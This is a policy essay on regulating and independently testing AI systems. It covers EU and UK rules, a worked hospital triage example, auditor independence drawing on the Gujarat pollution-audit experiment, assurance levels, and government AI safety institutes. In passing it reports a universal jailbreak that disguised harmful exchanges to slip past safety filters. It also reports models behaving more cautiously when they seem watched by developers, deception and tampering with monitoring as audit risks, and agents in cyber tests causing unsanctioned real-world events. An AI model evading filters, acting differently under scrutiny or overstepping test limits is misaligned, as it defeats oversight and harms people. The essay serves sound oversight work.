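When a model's developer also sells the finished product, the EU's AI Office generally supervises both, which avoids splitting them between two authorities. National authorities remain in charge in some fields with specialised supervisors, such as banking. When a small company builds on somebody else's model, the AI Office and the national authority still have to exchange information.

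### The UK: principles for existing regulators

Britain chose to regulate AI through its existing regulators rather than a single AI law. A government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles for them to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability; and the ability to contest a decision. The principles have no statutory force, so a regulator can act on them only through powers it already has.

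This approach is quicker to start and easier to adapt than the EU's, and it has produced some useful work. In the medicines regulator's AI Airlock programme, companies try out AI devices under supervision and the regulator learns which evidence to ask for. In finance, the Prudential Regulation Authority has had principles for model checking since 2024, which cover AI at banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Parliament did pass a law for driverless cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires vehicles to be authorised and to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is more demanding than matching the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

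The results therefore depend on the sector. A medicines regulator can keep an unsafe device off the market, but recruitment has no regulator of its own. A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants is regulated mainly by general equality and data protection law. Neither the sector regulators nor the AI Security Institute has clear authority over a developer that sells only the underlying model.

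Regulators are also short of skilled staff, and they compete with AI companies to hire them. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to help all its regulators prepare for AI, which the House of Commons science and technology committee called "clearly insufficient". Without people who can recognise a bad test, a regulator has little choice but to accept the company's summary.

EU law imposes stronger duties than UK law, but most of them won't apply until 2027 or 2028. Until then, hospital patients in both Britain and France depend mainly on medical device law.

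### A hospital triage assistant from start to finish

Suppose a small company wants to sell hospitals a triage assistant, which it has built on a general-purpose model rented from a large developer. When a patient arrives at an emergency department and describes the problem, the assistant asks questions and suggests how urgent the case is, and a nurse decides. All the numbers in this example are invented.

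Before the company begins, the developer and perhaps an outside evaluator have done the model-level test, which covers the model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards and tendencies. The medicines regulator doesn't need to repeat the test and has no laboratory for it. The results should identify exactly which version of the model the company is renting.

Tests of the underlying model can't establish that a medical assistant built on it is safe for patients, even if the model passes medical examinations. An examination question includes the relevant facts, but a frightened patient may leave out an important one. Model-level safeguards can even cause a medical problem. For instance, a filter that stops the model from discussing lethal doses might make the assistant refuse to continue when somebody reports an overdose.

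**The test on past and current cases.** The medicines regulator, or the body that assesses devices for it, starts with the intended use: which patients, which languages, and whether the nurse sees the suggestion before or after forming an opinion. The company then runs the assistant while nurses work as usual, without showing anyone its suggestions. Later, doctors who don't know what it suggested judge how urgent each case was.

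If the hospital sees 300 patients a day and 2% need immediate treatment, collecting 300 urgent cases will take 50 days. If the assistant recognises all of them, that is enough to support a 1% limit on missed cases. But if one patient in ten speaks English as a second language, collecting 300 urgent cases from that group would take 500 days. Ten similar hospitals could do it in 50 days, so a regulator that wants results for smaller groups should organise a shared trial instead of leaving each company to find its own hospitals.

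The regulator also has to limit false alarms, because an assistant that flagged every patient as urgent would miss no urgent cases. If the assistant wrongly flags 10% of the non-urgent patients, it adds about 29 people a day to the 6 who need immediate care. Some of those 6 might then wait longer than they would have without the assistant.

The silent run doesn't show how nurses respond to the advice. They might ignore it after too many false alarms, or stop looking carefully because they trust it. The regulator therefore needs a comparison like the one in the Swedish mammography trial. Suppose that nurses miss 5% of urgent cases alone and 3% with the assistant. The trial would need about 1,500 urgent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 2% of arrivals are urgent, that requires 150,000 patients in total, which is more than the Swedish trial had, although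 ten hospitals would see that many in 50 days. A regulator could reasonably allow the assistant into a few hospitals after the silent run and make wider sale depend on the trial's results.

The developer knows about the model and the company knows about the patients, so each needs the other's information to judge the product.

| Information | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, and how long it will remain available | Developer | Company and regulator |
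| Known weaknesses, such as poor results in some languages | Developer | Company and regulator |
| What the safety filters block | Developer | Company |
| Evidence from model-level tests that is too sensitive to publish | Developer or AI safety institute | Regulator |
| Notice of any change to the model or its filters | Developer | Company, then regulator |
| Missed cases and near misses | Hospitals | Company and regulator |
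| Faults that seem to come from the model itself | Company or regulator | Developer and the authority for general-purpose models |

The last row is easy to neglect. If hospitals find that the assistant overlooks heart attacks when a patient mentions anxiety, the company can add an instruction that corrects this in its own product. But a telephone advice service built on the same model will still have the fault, and only the developer can fix it for everyone.

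Contracts could cover most of this exchange, but a small company has little bargaining power over a large developer. A medicines regulator could refuse to clear any product whose maker cannot supply the information. That would put pressure on developers that want medical customers, without giving the regulator any authority over them.

A year later the developer announces that it will withdraw the old version of the model and offers a better one. The company should not switch automatically, so it first runs both versions on a private set of stored cases that the developer has never seen. Of 300 urgent cases, the old version misses 9 and the new one misses 7.

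The total has improved, but it doesn't show how individual cases changed. The new version might correct 7 old mistakes and make 5 new ones. That is probably acceptable if the new mistakes are scattered, but if all 5 involve older diabetic patients who had heart attacks without chest pain, the new version has a dangerous weakness that the old one lacked. The regulator should therefore ask for a case-by-case comparison and separate results for important groups of patients.

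A plan agreed in advance could cover routine changes, such as a rewritten instruction or a small update that passes the stored cases with no new pattern of errors. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require another. A switch to a different generation of model would normally fall outside such a plan. The company would then have to repeat the silent run and, if nurses respond differently to the new assistant's advice, at least part of the trial with nurses. If the product had been on the EU market since before August 2028, the switch would probably also count as a significant design change and end the product's exemption from the AI Act.

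All this takes months, and the hospitals need a working assistant in the meantime. If the developer withdraws the old version with a few weeks' notice, the hospitals must either use an untested version or go back to triage without an assistant. The regulator can prepare for this when it first clears the product by requiring the company to show that it has a contract for continued access to the tested version and that nurses can manage the department with the assistant switched off.

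## Who could carry out the tests?

The medicines regulator in the triage example has no laboratory for testing general-purpose models, so it has to rely on someone else's test results. How far it can trust them depends on who ran the tests. The table gives a rough judgement of the main candidates.

| Tester | Skill | Access | Independence | Security | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest for its own models | Complete | None | The model stays in the company | Largest budgets and most computing power |
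| Private evaluator | High, often in one field | What the developer grants | Varies with funding and personal ties | Varies | A few dozen staff at best-known bodies |
| University | High in research, low in auditing | Usually the public version | Good, if staff have no stake in the developer | Probably weakest | Many researchers, few available full-time |
| Certification body or audit firm | High in procedures, lower in model behaviour | Used to confidential records | Formal rules, but the client usually pays | Established confidentiality rules | Large firms with few AI specialists |
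| Government institute | High in weapons and cyberattacks | Voluntary, unless a law requires it | No fees to lose, but open to political pressure | Can handle classified material | Over 100 technical staff in the UK, far fewer resources in the US |

### What each tester can offer

Developers will run most of the tests under any law, because they know their models best. Outside testers have a fraction of developers' staff, tools and computing power, according to Brundage and colleagues, and rarely get more than a few weeks with a model. But a developer's safety team may face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to avoid delaying a release. People who have built a model together may also overlook the same dangers. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner disasters as a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work.

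A rival developer would have the skill to test a model without its own developer's motive to pass it. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some people thought this unlikely because competition is so fierce. A rival would also gain from a bad result and might learn trade secrets.

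Most private evaluators specialise. Apollo Research mainly looks for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce studies models' internal workings. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether safeguards hold. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and has also examined companies' own reasoning about risk, including an Anthropic report on the danger that Claude models would commit sabotage. No single evaluator covers every risk, so a full audit would probably need a lead auditor that hires specialists and is responsible for the whole result.

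The tester's identity can affect the result. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying whom they appeared to be talking to. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI developer, although the effects were small on average, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* If the same happens in safety tests, a developer's staff will see a slightly more cautious model than the public does, which is a reason for outsiders to run some of the tests without saying who they are.

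Universities have many people with the technical skills, but few of them have audited a company. Brundage and colleagues suggest training professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to take part in audits, which would give them extra income and experience. But some students will want jobs at the companies they test, and a university laboratory would probably struggle to protect an unreleased model from theft. Universities are better placed to study released models and to repeat a sample of other testers' work.

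Certification bodies and audit firms already examine medical devices, company accounts and computer security. If they are accredited, a recognised authority has checked their competence and impartiality. They are suited to product-level tests, where the law sets out a procedure, and to checking whether a company follows its own rules. They are less prepared to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an AI audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence.

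Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge that other testers lack. But Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to do most of the auditing under public rules, because governments struggle to hire specialists and a single official tester would concentrate power. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could expect to do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic's June framework (2026) is more open to a public tester and allows for a government body that could eventually replace private evaluators.

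### When the company chooses and pays its tester

If a developer can choose its own evaluator and is in a hurry, it has a reason to hire one that usually reports no problems over one that often reports them. Evaluators know this, so their reports can become more lenient without anyone offering a bribe. Price competition adds to the problem. A developer that wants only a certificate will hire the cheapest evaluator, and the easiest way for an evaluator to lower its price is to do less testing.

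Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because the next contract may still depend on that result. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as an extreme case. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm could therefore end up auditing work it had helped to design, for a client it could hardly afford to lose.

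Evaluators' need for access to AI models can compromise their independence, just as funding can. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still needs their cooperation to examine the next model. An evaluator in that position might soften a finding to keep its access.

Personal ties raise further doubts. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. These ties don't show that METR's findings were wrong, and they are hard to avoid in a small field. For example, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, lists contributors who have since moved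 to Anthropic, OpenAI and a California state agency.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't resolve these conflicts. It calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards, but Desai points out that it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different degrees of scrutiny. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from strict entry rules. Her objection is still strong, because a developer could satisfy the accord by hiring the firm that designed its safeguards.

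### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

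Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

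The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
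- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of the plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but standard audits led to citations for only 7%.

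Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports that emissions fell by 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much tougher on the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

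The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody repeated their checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. The researchers followed the plants for only two years, and they caution that colleges and auditors might eventually collude. The experiment persuaded Gujarat to introduce random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice in the assignments.

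### How far the results carry over to AI

AI evaluators face much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors, so similar reforms would probably make their reports more honest. The size of the effect is much less certain. Brundage and colleagues say the evidence on other ways of paying auditors is limited, and don't recommend a particular model.

Repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar readings, but teams that test the same AI model may disagree because one wrote better instructions or gave the model more computing power. A regulator that cut evaluators' pay for disagreeing with a second team might therefore punish the more skilful team. Repeat checks would work best for automated tests with a fixed budget. For other tests, a second team could read the transcripts and judge whether they support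 the first team's conclusions.

The market for AI testing is also much smaller than the one in the experiment, which had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three evaluators could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer would have a one in three chance of drawing the same evaluator for its next model. Random assignment would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one. But each evaluator would expect to need the developer's cooperation again soon, so a law would also have to guarantee evaluators access.

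Finally, honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to punish the worst polluters. A law that requires honest AI tests but attaches no consequences to bad results may improve the reports without making the models safer.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Anthropic's framework would require every large frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question the company. OpenAI proposes two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check that they follow the safety rules, and those above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. These assessments would first cover how far AI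 is speeding up its own development, how companies use powerful models internally, and whether the models are secure against theft.

**Licensing.** OpenAI proposes that CAISI write the standards for assessors and certify those that meet them. Anthropic suggests only that governments explore a licensing system. Licensing would keep out unqualified testers, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed tester. Gujarat had lenient audits even though all its auditors held certificates.

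**Financial ties.** Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would certify their independence, which could include disclosing their funding, shares, board seats and past employment. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists own shares if they disclose them. They also want evaluators to avoid depending on one client. In other industries, concern typically starts when a client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Frontier AI evaluators would find it hard to stay below that level. For example, an evaluator whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each.

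Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, as in Gujarat. This would prevent a developer from withholding payment after a bad report, but only if developers don't control the fund. Governments, insurers or business customers could also pay. Insurers have a reason to want accurate tests because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they may care little about harms they don't cover.

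**Ratings and random assignment.** Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. This is the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. However, Anthropic presents it as an option, so developers would still choose their evaluators by default. Ratings would also need to draw on some repeat testing, because a well-argued report can still miss a danger.

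Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely. OpenAI's plan would have the technical assessments sent to CAISI and does not ask for them to be published. That protects secrets better, but the public would depend on what officials choose to release.

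In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He also worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them.

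Chiodo's first objection goes too far, because a complete report could help an attacker. Anthropic's framework includes a reasonable compromise, which is to let the evaluator read the removed passages and say publicly whether the company had good reason to remove them. Chiodo's worry about friendships is harder to answer, though rotating the evaluators would help.

Evaluators may also stay quiet because they fear a lawsuit, for example if their report causes a developer's share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

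On the evidence from Gujarat, a legislature should prioritize having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator, and having a sample of the evaluator's work checked. Licensing and disclosure are easier to introduce but would probably do less on their own.

### What a full audit would examine

An independent evaluator can still reach a misleading conclusion by examining too little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, including the models it uses only internally and the security of its servers. Parts that pass separate tests can also be dangerous when combined. For example, a model that is safe in conversation may cause harm once it can use other software.

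Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would examine the company's models and safeguards, its computing hardware and how that hardware is used, and how the company makes decisions. Records of computing power could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

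Each of the paper's four levels of assurance includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, safeguards that can be switched off, some internal documents and key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
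| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal signals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing power and past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, including tampering with the monitoring |
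| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, hardware samples and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but the auditor would have taken much of the company's account on trust. At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At the third, they could say with some confidence that the company had not hidden a major training run. The fourth level is meant for cases where even a hostile government must be able to rely on the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

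The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. A small team that discloses its conflicts of interest could carry out a first-level audit, but someone other than the audited company would have to fund a third-level one. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report one of the first audits at the lowest level. In January 2026, they thought that third-level audits might become feasible in early 2027 and fourth-level audits in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

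More access doesn't make up for lax rules. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulations, which generally require companies to have safety policies without specifying how strict those policies must be. One proposal is for governments to set an acceptable level of risk in certain areas and let private bodies find efficient ways of staying below it. That would give auditors a firmer standard to check against, but they would also need to measure the risk reliably, which today's tests often can't do.

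Without such a standard, a favourable audit could do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company could cite a shallow audit in court as proof that it had been careful. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

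### The evaluator market and the making of a profession

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. By September, Curi described a race to become the trusted evaluators. The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, but some officials and AI executives thought the established safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Larger firms such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many existing evaluations focus on performance and leave out how often a model creates security flaws in software.

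Evaluators have started to agree on common rules. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and four other bodies founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and also covers their access and their freedom to choose methods. The standard is voluntary and was written by the organisations it governs.

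Accountants are also entering the field. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' association (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are clearly better than a single certificate, although an agent may change several times between tests.

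Members of a profession have to agree on what a competent practitioner should know, which standards to apply, and who can expel those who do bad work. In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a study of how AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and vouching for them, could become a profession. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports that practitioners had no universally accepted standards and did not agree on who should write them. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to do so.

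The institute thought companies might buy assurance voluntarily to protect their reputations and win customers' trust. But the practitioners it interviewed said companies had too little incentive to do so without regulation, especially rules on liability. One who worked on certifying AI audits thought compulsory audits would be the simplest way to create a profession.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors through a basic certificate and additional ones for specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risk. Researchers without a certificate could still do technical work under supervision. They also propose an oversight body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors that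 did poor work. To reduce the risk of capture, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

If a law requires audits, demand for them could grow faster than the supply of auditors. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, while Anthropic's proposed federal law would allow only six months. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably audit the whole frontier industry at the lower levels of assurance by drawing on universities and larger firms, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest. They warn that requiring more of auditors than they can deliver would encourage them to cut corners.

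## What part would government AI safety institutes play?

Some governments test AI systems themselves, through bodies usually called AI safety institutes. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither is a regulator. A law requiring safety testing could keep them as advisers or give them some regulatory powers.

### The British institute

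The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no founding statute, so ministers could change its duties, or close it, without asking Parliament. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of government money, and by 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, puts the latest addition at £500 million, but that sum also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is hard to tell how much more the institute will get.

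By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Some were open models that anyone could have tested. Much of what the institute learns stays private. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how it shares findings with companies, national security officials and other governments through day-to-day contact. The public mostly gets general trends, research papers and software.

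Some of those trends would be useful to a regulator. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if a company restricts a dangerous cyber ability today, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability within about half a year. A regulator that relies on the company's safeguards has roughly that long to prepare.

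The institute's remit has narrowed. Its founding document said it would test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he told the UK Parliament that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". It still studies how AI influences people, including whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked. But an equality regulator that wanted help testing recruitment software for bias would probably have to get it from another body.

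### The American institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The department created CAISI in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, without an act of Congress. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, far less than the British institute started with.

CAISI makes up for some of this by borrowing expertise. It leads a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials announced the newest agreements with developers in May 2026 but did not disclose the terms or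 what controls they might impose after a bad result.

CAISI has published few of its more than 40 evaluations. One published evaluation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine public benchmarks and an internal test of moving software tools from one programming language to another. A comparison like this helps officials judge how far behind Chinese developers are, but it is less useful for safety because most of the benchmarks measure general ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

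### Counterparts and the international network

Most other institutes are smaller and do more research than testing. The EU's AI Office has a different legal role, supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act.

| Body | Where it sits | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Science ministry | Testing frontier models, research on safeguards | None |
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | National security tests, voluntary standards | None of its own |
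| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervising general-purpose models | The Commission can demand access, impose fines and restrict a model |
| Japan's institute | Government agency for information technology | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | None |
| Singapore's institute | University research centre | Testing methods, joint exercises | None |
| Canada's institute | Federal industry department | Funding and carrying out research | None |
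| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities and research bodies | Research and international exchanges | None |

China's counterpart, launched in 2025, is closer to a joint office for existing research bodies than to a testing laboratory. Foreign institutes can talk to it, but it can't tell them what a Chinese company's next model will be able to do.

The pattern is much the same in the wider group of countries without a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues found that governments in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings.

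Several institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began work in November 2024 under a different name. Its members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada, but not China. They run joint tests to compare methods. Some countries also have agreements with each other in pairs. In the spring and summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute announced closer work with Australia and Germany.

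The network could eventually prevent much duplicated work. If Canada trusted a British test, the developer would have to hand over an unprotected version of its model only once, and there would be one fewer place from which somebody could steal it. That depends on members using comparable methods, and on the developer and its home government allowing the results to be shared abroad.

### Influence without powers

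The British institute has none of a regulator's usual powers. It cannot demand evidence, set binding standards or punish those who ignore them. Nor can it keep a product off the market, as regulators in some sectors can. In the words of its founding document, it "will not determine government regulation".

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. Two of the ten gaps the committee found in Britain's rules were the lack of a legal power to obtain access and the lack of a power to stop a release.

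An institute can still prompt changes by finding a problem that the developer wants to fix. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that testers from UK AISI and CAISI had attacked several versions of the filters that check requests to its models and the models' answers, including filters for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic restructured the filters to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that trick.

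This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws that a developer's own staff have missed. But the account comes from Anthropic, and the company changed the filters around the models without changing the models' abilities. The fix also suited Anthropic, which could strengthen its safeguards and still release its product. Voluntary cooperation would be harder if testers found that a model should not go on sale at all.

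Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Outsiders can't see how many of these the developers fixed, how quickly they did so, or whether they released any model before fixing them. A law could require developers to respond to such findings in writing, which would make the institute's advice harder to ignore without giving the institute the power to block releases.

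The US government has influence that CAISI itself lacks. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic wanted to offer Claude Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations, beyond the 50 that already had it. The White House opposed the plan, although no testing law gave it a veto. It cited national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well. A company that voluntarily submits a model to CAISI therefore knows that other parts of the government may act on what the testers find.

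### Running the tests

A testing law could require the institute to test the models itself. The institute has classified knowledge and doesn't depend on fees from developers. Its results would also be easier to compare if one team examined every frontier model than if several private evaluators used different methods.

Government institutes have limited capacity to test models. The UK institute has some of the best technical staff in any government, and it tested thirty models in about two years, while thousands of products already use these models. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told the Guardian in February 2024 that the institute had started well but risked becoming responsible for examining an ever larger number of models. He wanted it to set standards that other governments and companies could follow instead of trying to do everything itself. Faculty did contract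 work for the institute and could expect more business if private firms did the testing.

Warner's argument is right about products but weaker for frontier models, because only a few companies make them and some of the most important tests require secret government information. OpenAI's plan for compulsory evaluation by CAISI makes the same distinction and would cover only the most capable models. Giving up testing altogether also carries a risk, because a team that stops testing new models will soon know less about them than the people it is supposed to guide.

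Whoever runs the tests is also responsible for any accidents they cause. During the British institute's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations, and the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned events in ten runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A law that made the institute the official tester would need to say who checks that its tests are contained, because its ministry would otherwise be supervising itself.

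### Writing the methods

One well-designed test can serve every developer and evaluator, so writing test methods makes better use of an institute's small staff. The British institute already does a lot of this. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami.

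Putting those methods into law is riskier. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute had just warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If a statute named a particular test, companies might keep running it for years after models had learned to recognise it. A safer law would require whichever version the institute currently recommends and give developers a short period to object to changes.

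An institute's technical staff can work out how to measure whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but they should not decide alone how much help is too much. That question is partly political, because the answer trades a risk to everybody against benefits to medicine and research. The MPs' committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, which would leave the institute to design the measurement and ministers to set the limit.

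### Certifying other testers

If private evaluators do most of the testing, somebody has to decide which are competent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set the requirements, starting with firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify the firms that meet them. UKAS already accredits laboratories and inspection bodies in other industries. Government buyers would get a list of approved suppliers, and the firms could use the certificate to win private customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its current remit as a research body.

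Today's tests can't support certifying a model as safe. Certifying a testing firm requires a more modest claim, and it is easier to show that a firm has skilled staff, secure computers and sensible procedures.

Certification of testing firms should depend on more than paperwork. Medical laboratories regularly receive samples whose contents the organiser already knows, and have to report what is in them. An AI safety institute could similarly give each firm seeking certification a model with a dangerous ability that the institute had hidden. A firm that missed it would need to improve before testing anything important. Passing would not prove that the firm could find every danger, but it would be better evidence than a list of its employees' qualifications.

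A separate accreditation body would also prevent a conflict of interest. If one institute tested models, wrote the testing methods and licensed every other tester, it would in effect decide who was allowed to disagree with it.

### Advising sector regulators

The medicines regulator in the triage example had no source of its own for information about the underlying model. An institute could tell it, in confidence, that one version of the model becomes unreliable in long conversations, or that the developer's latest update has weakened a safeguard. The regulator would then know what to look for in the company's own evidence.

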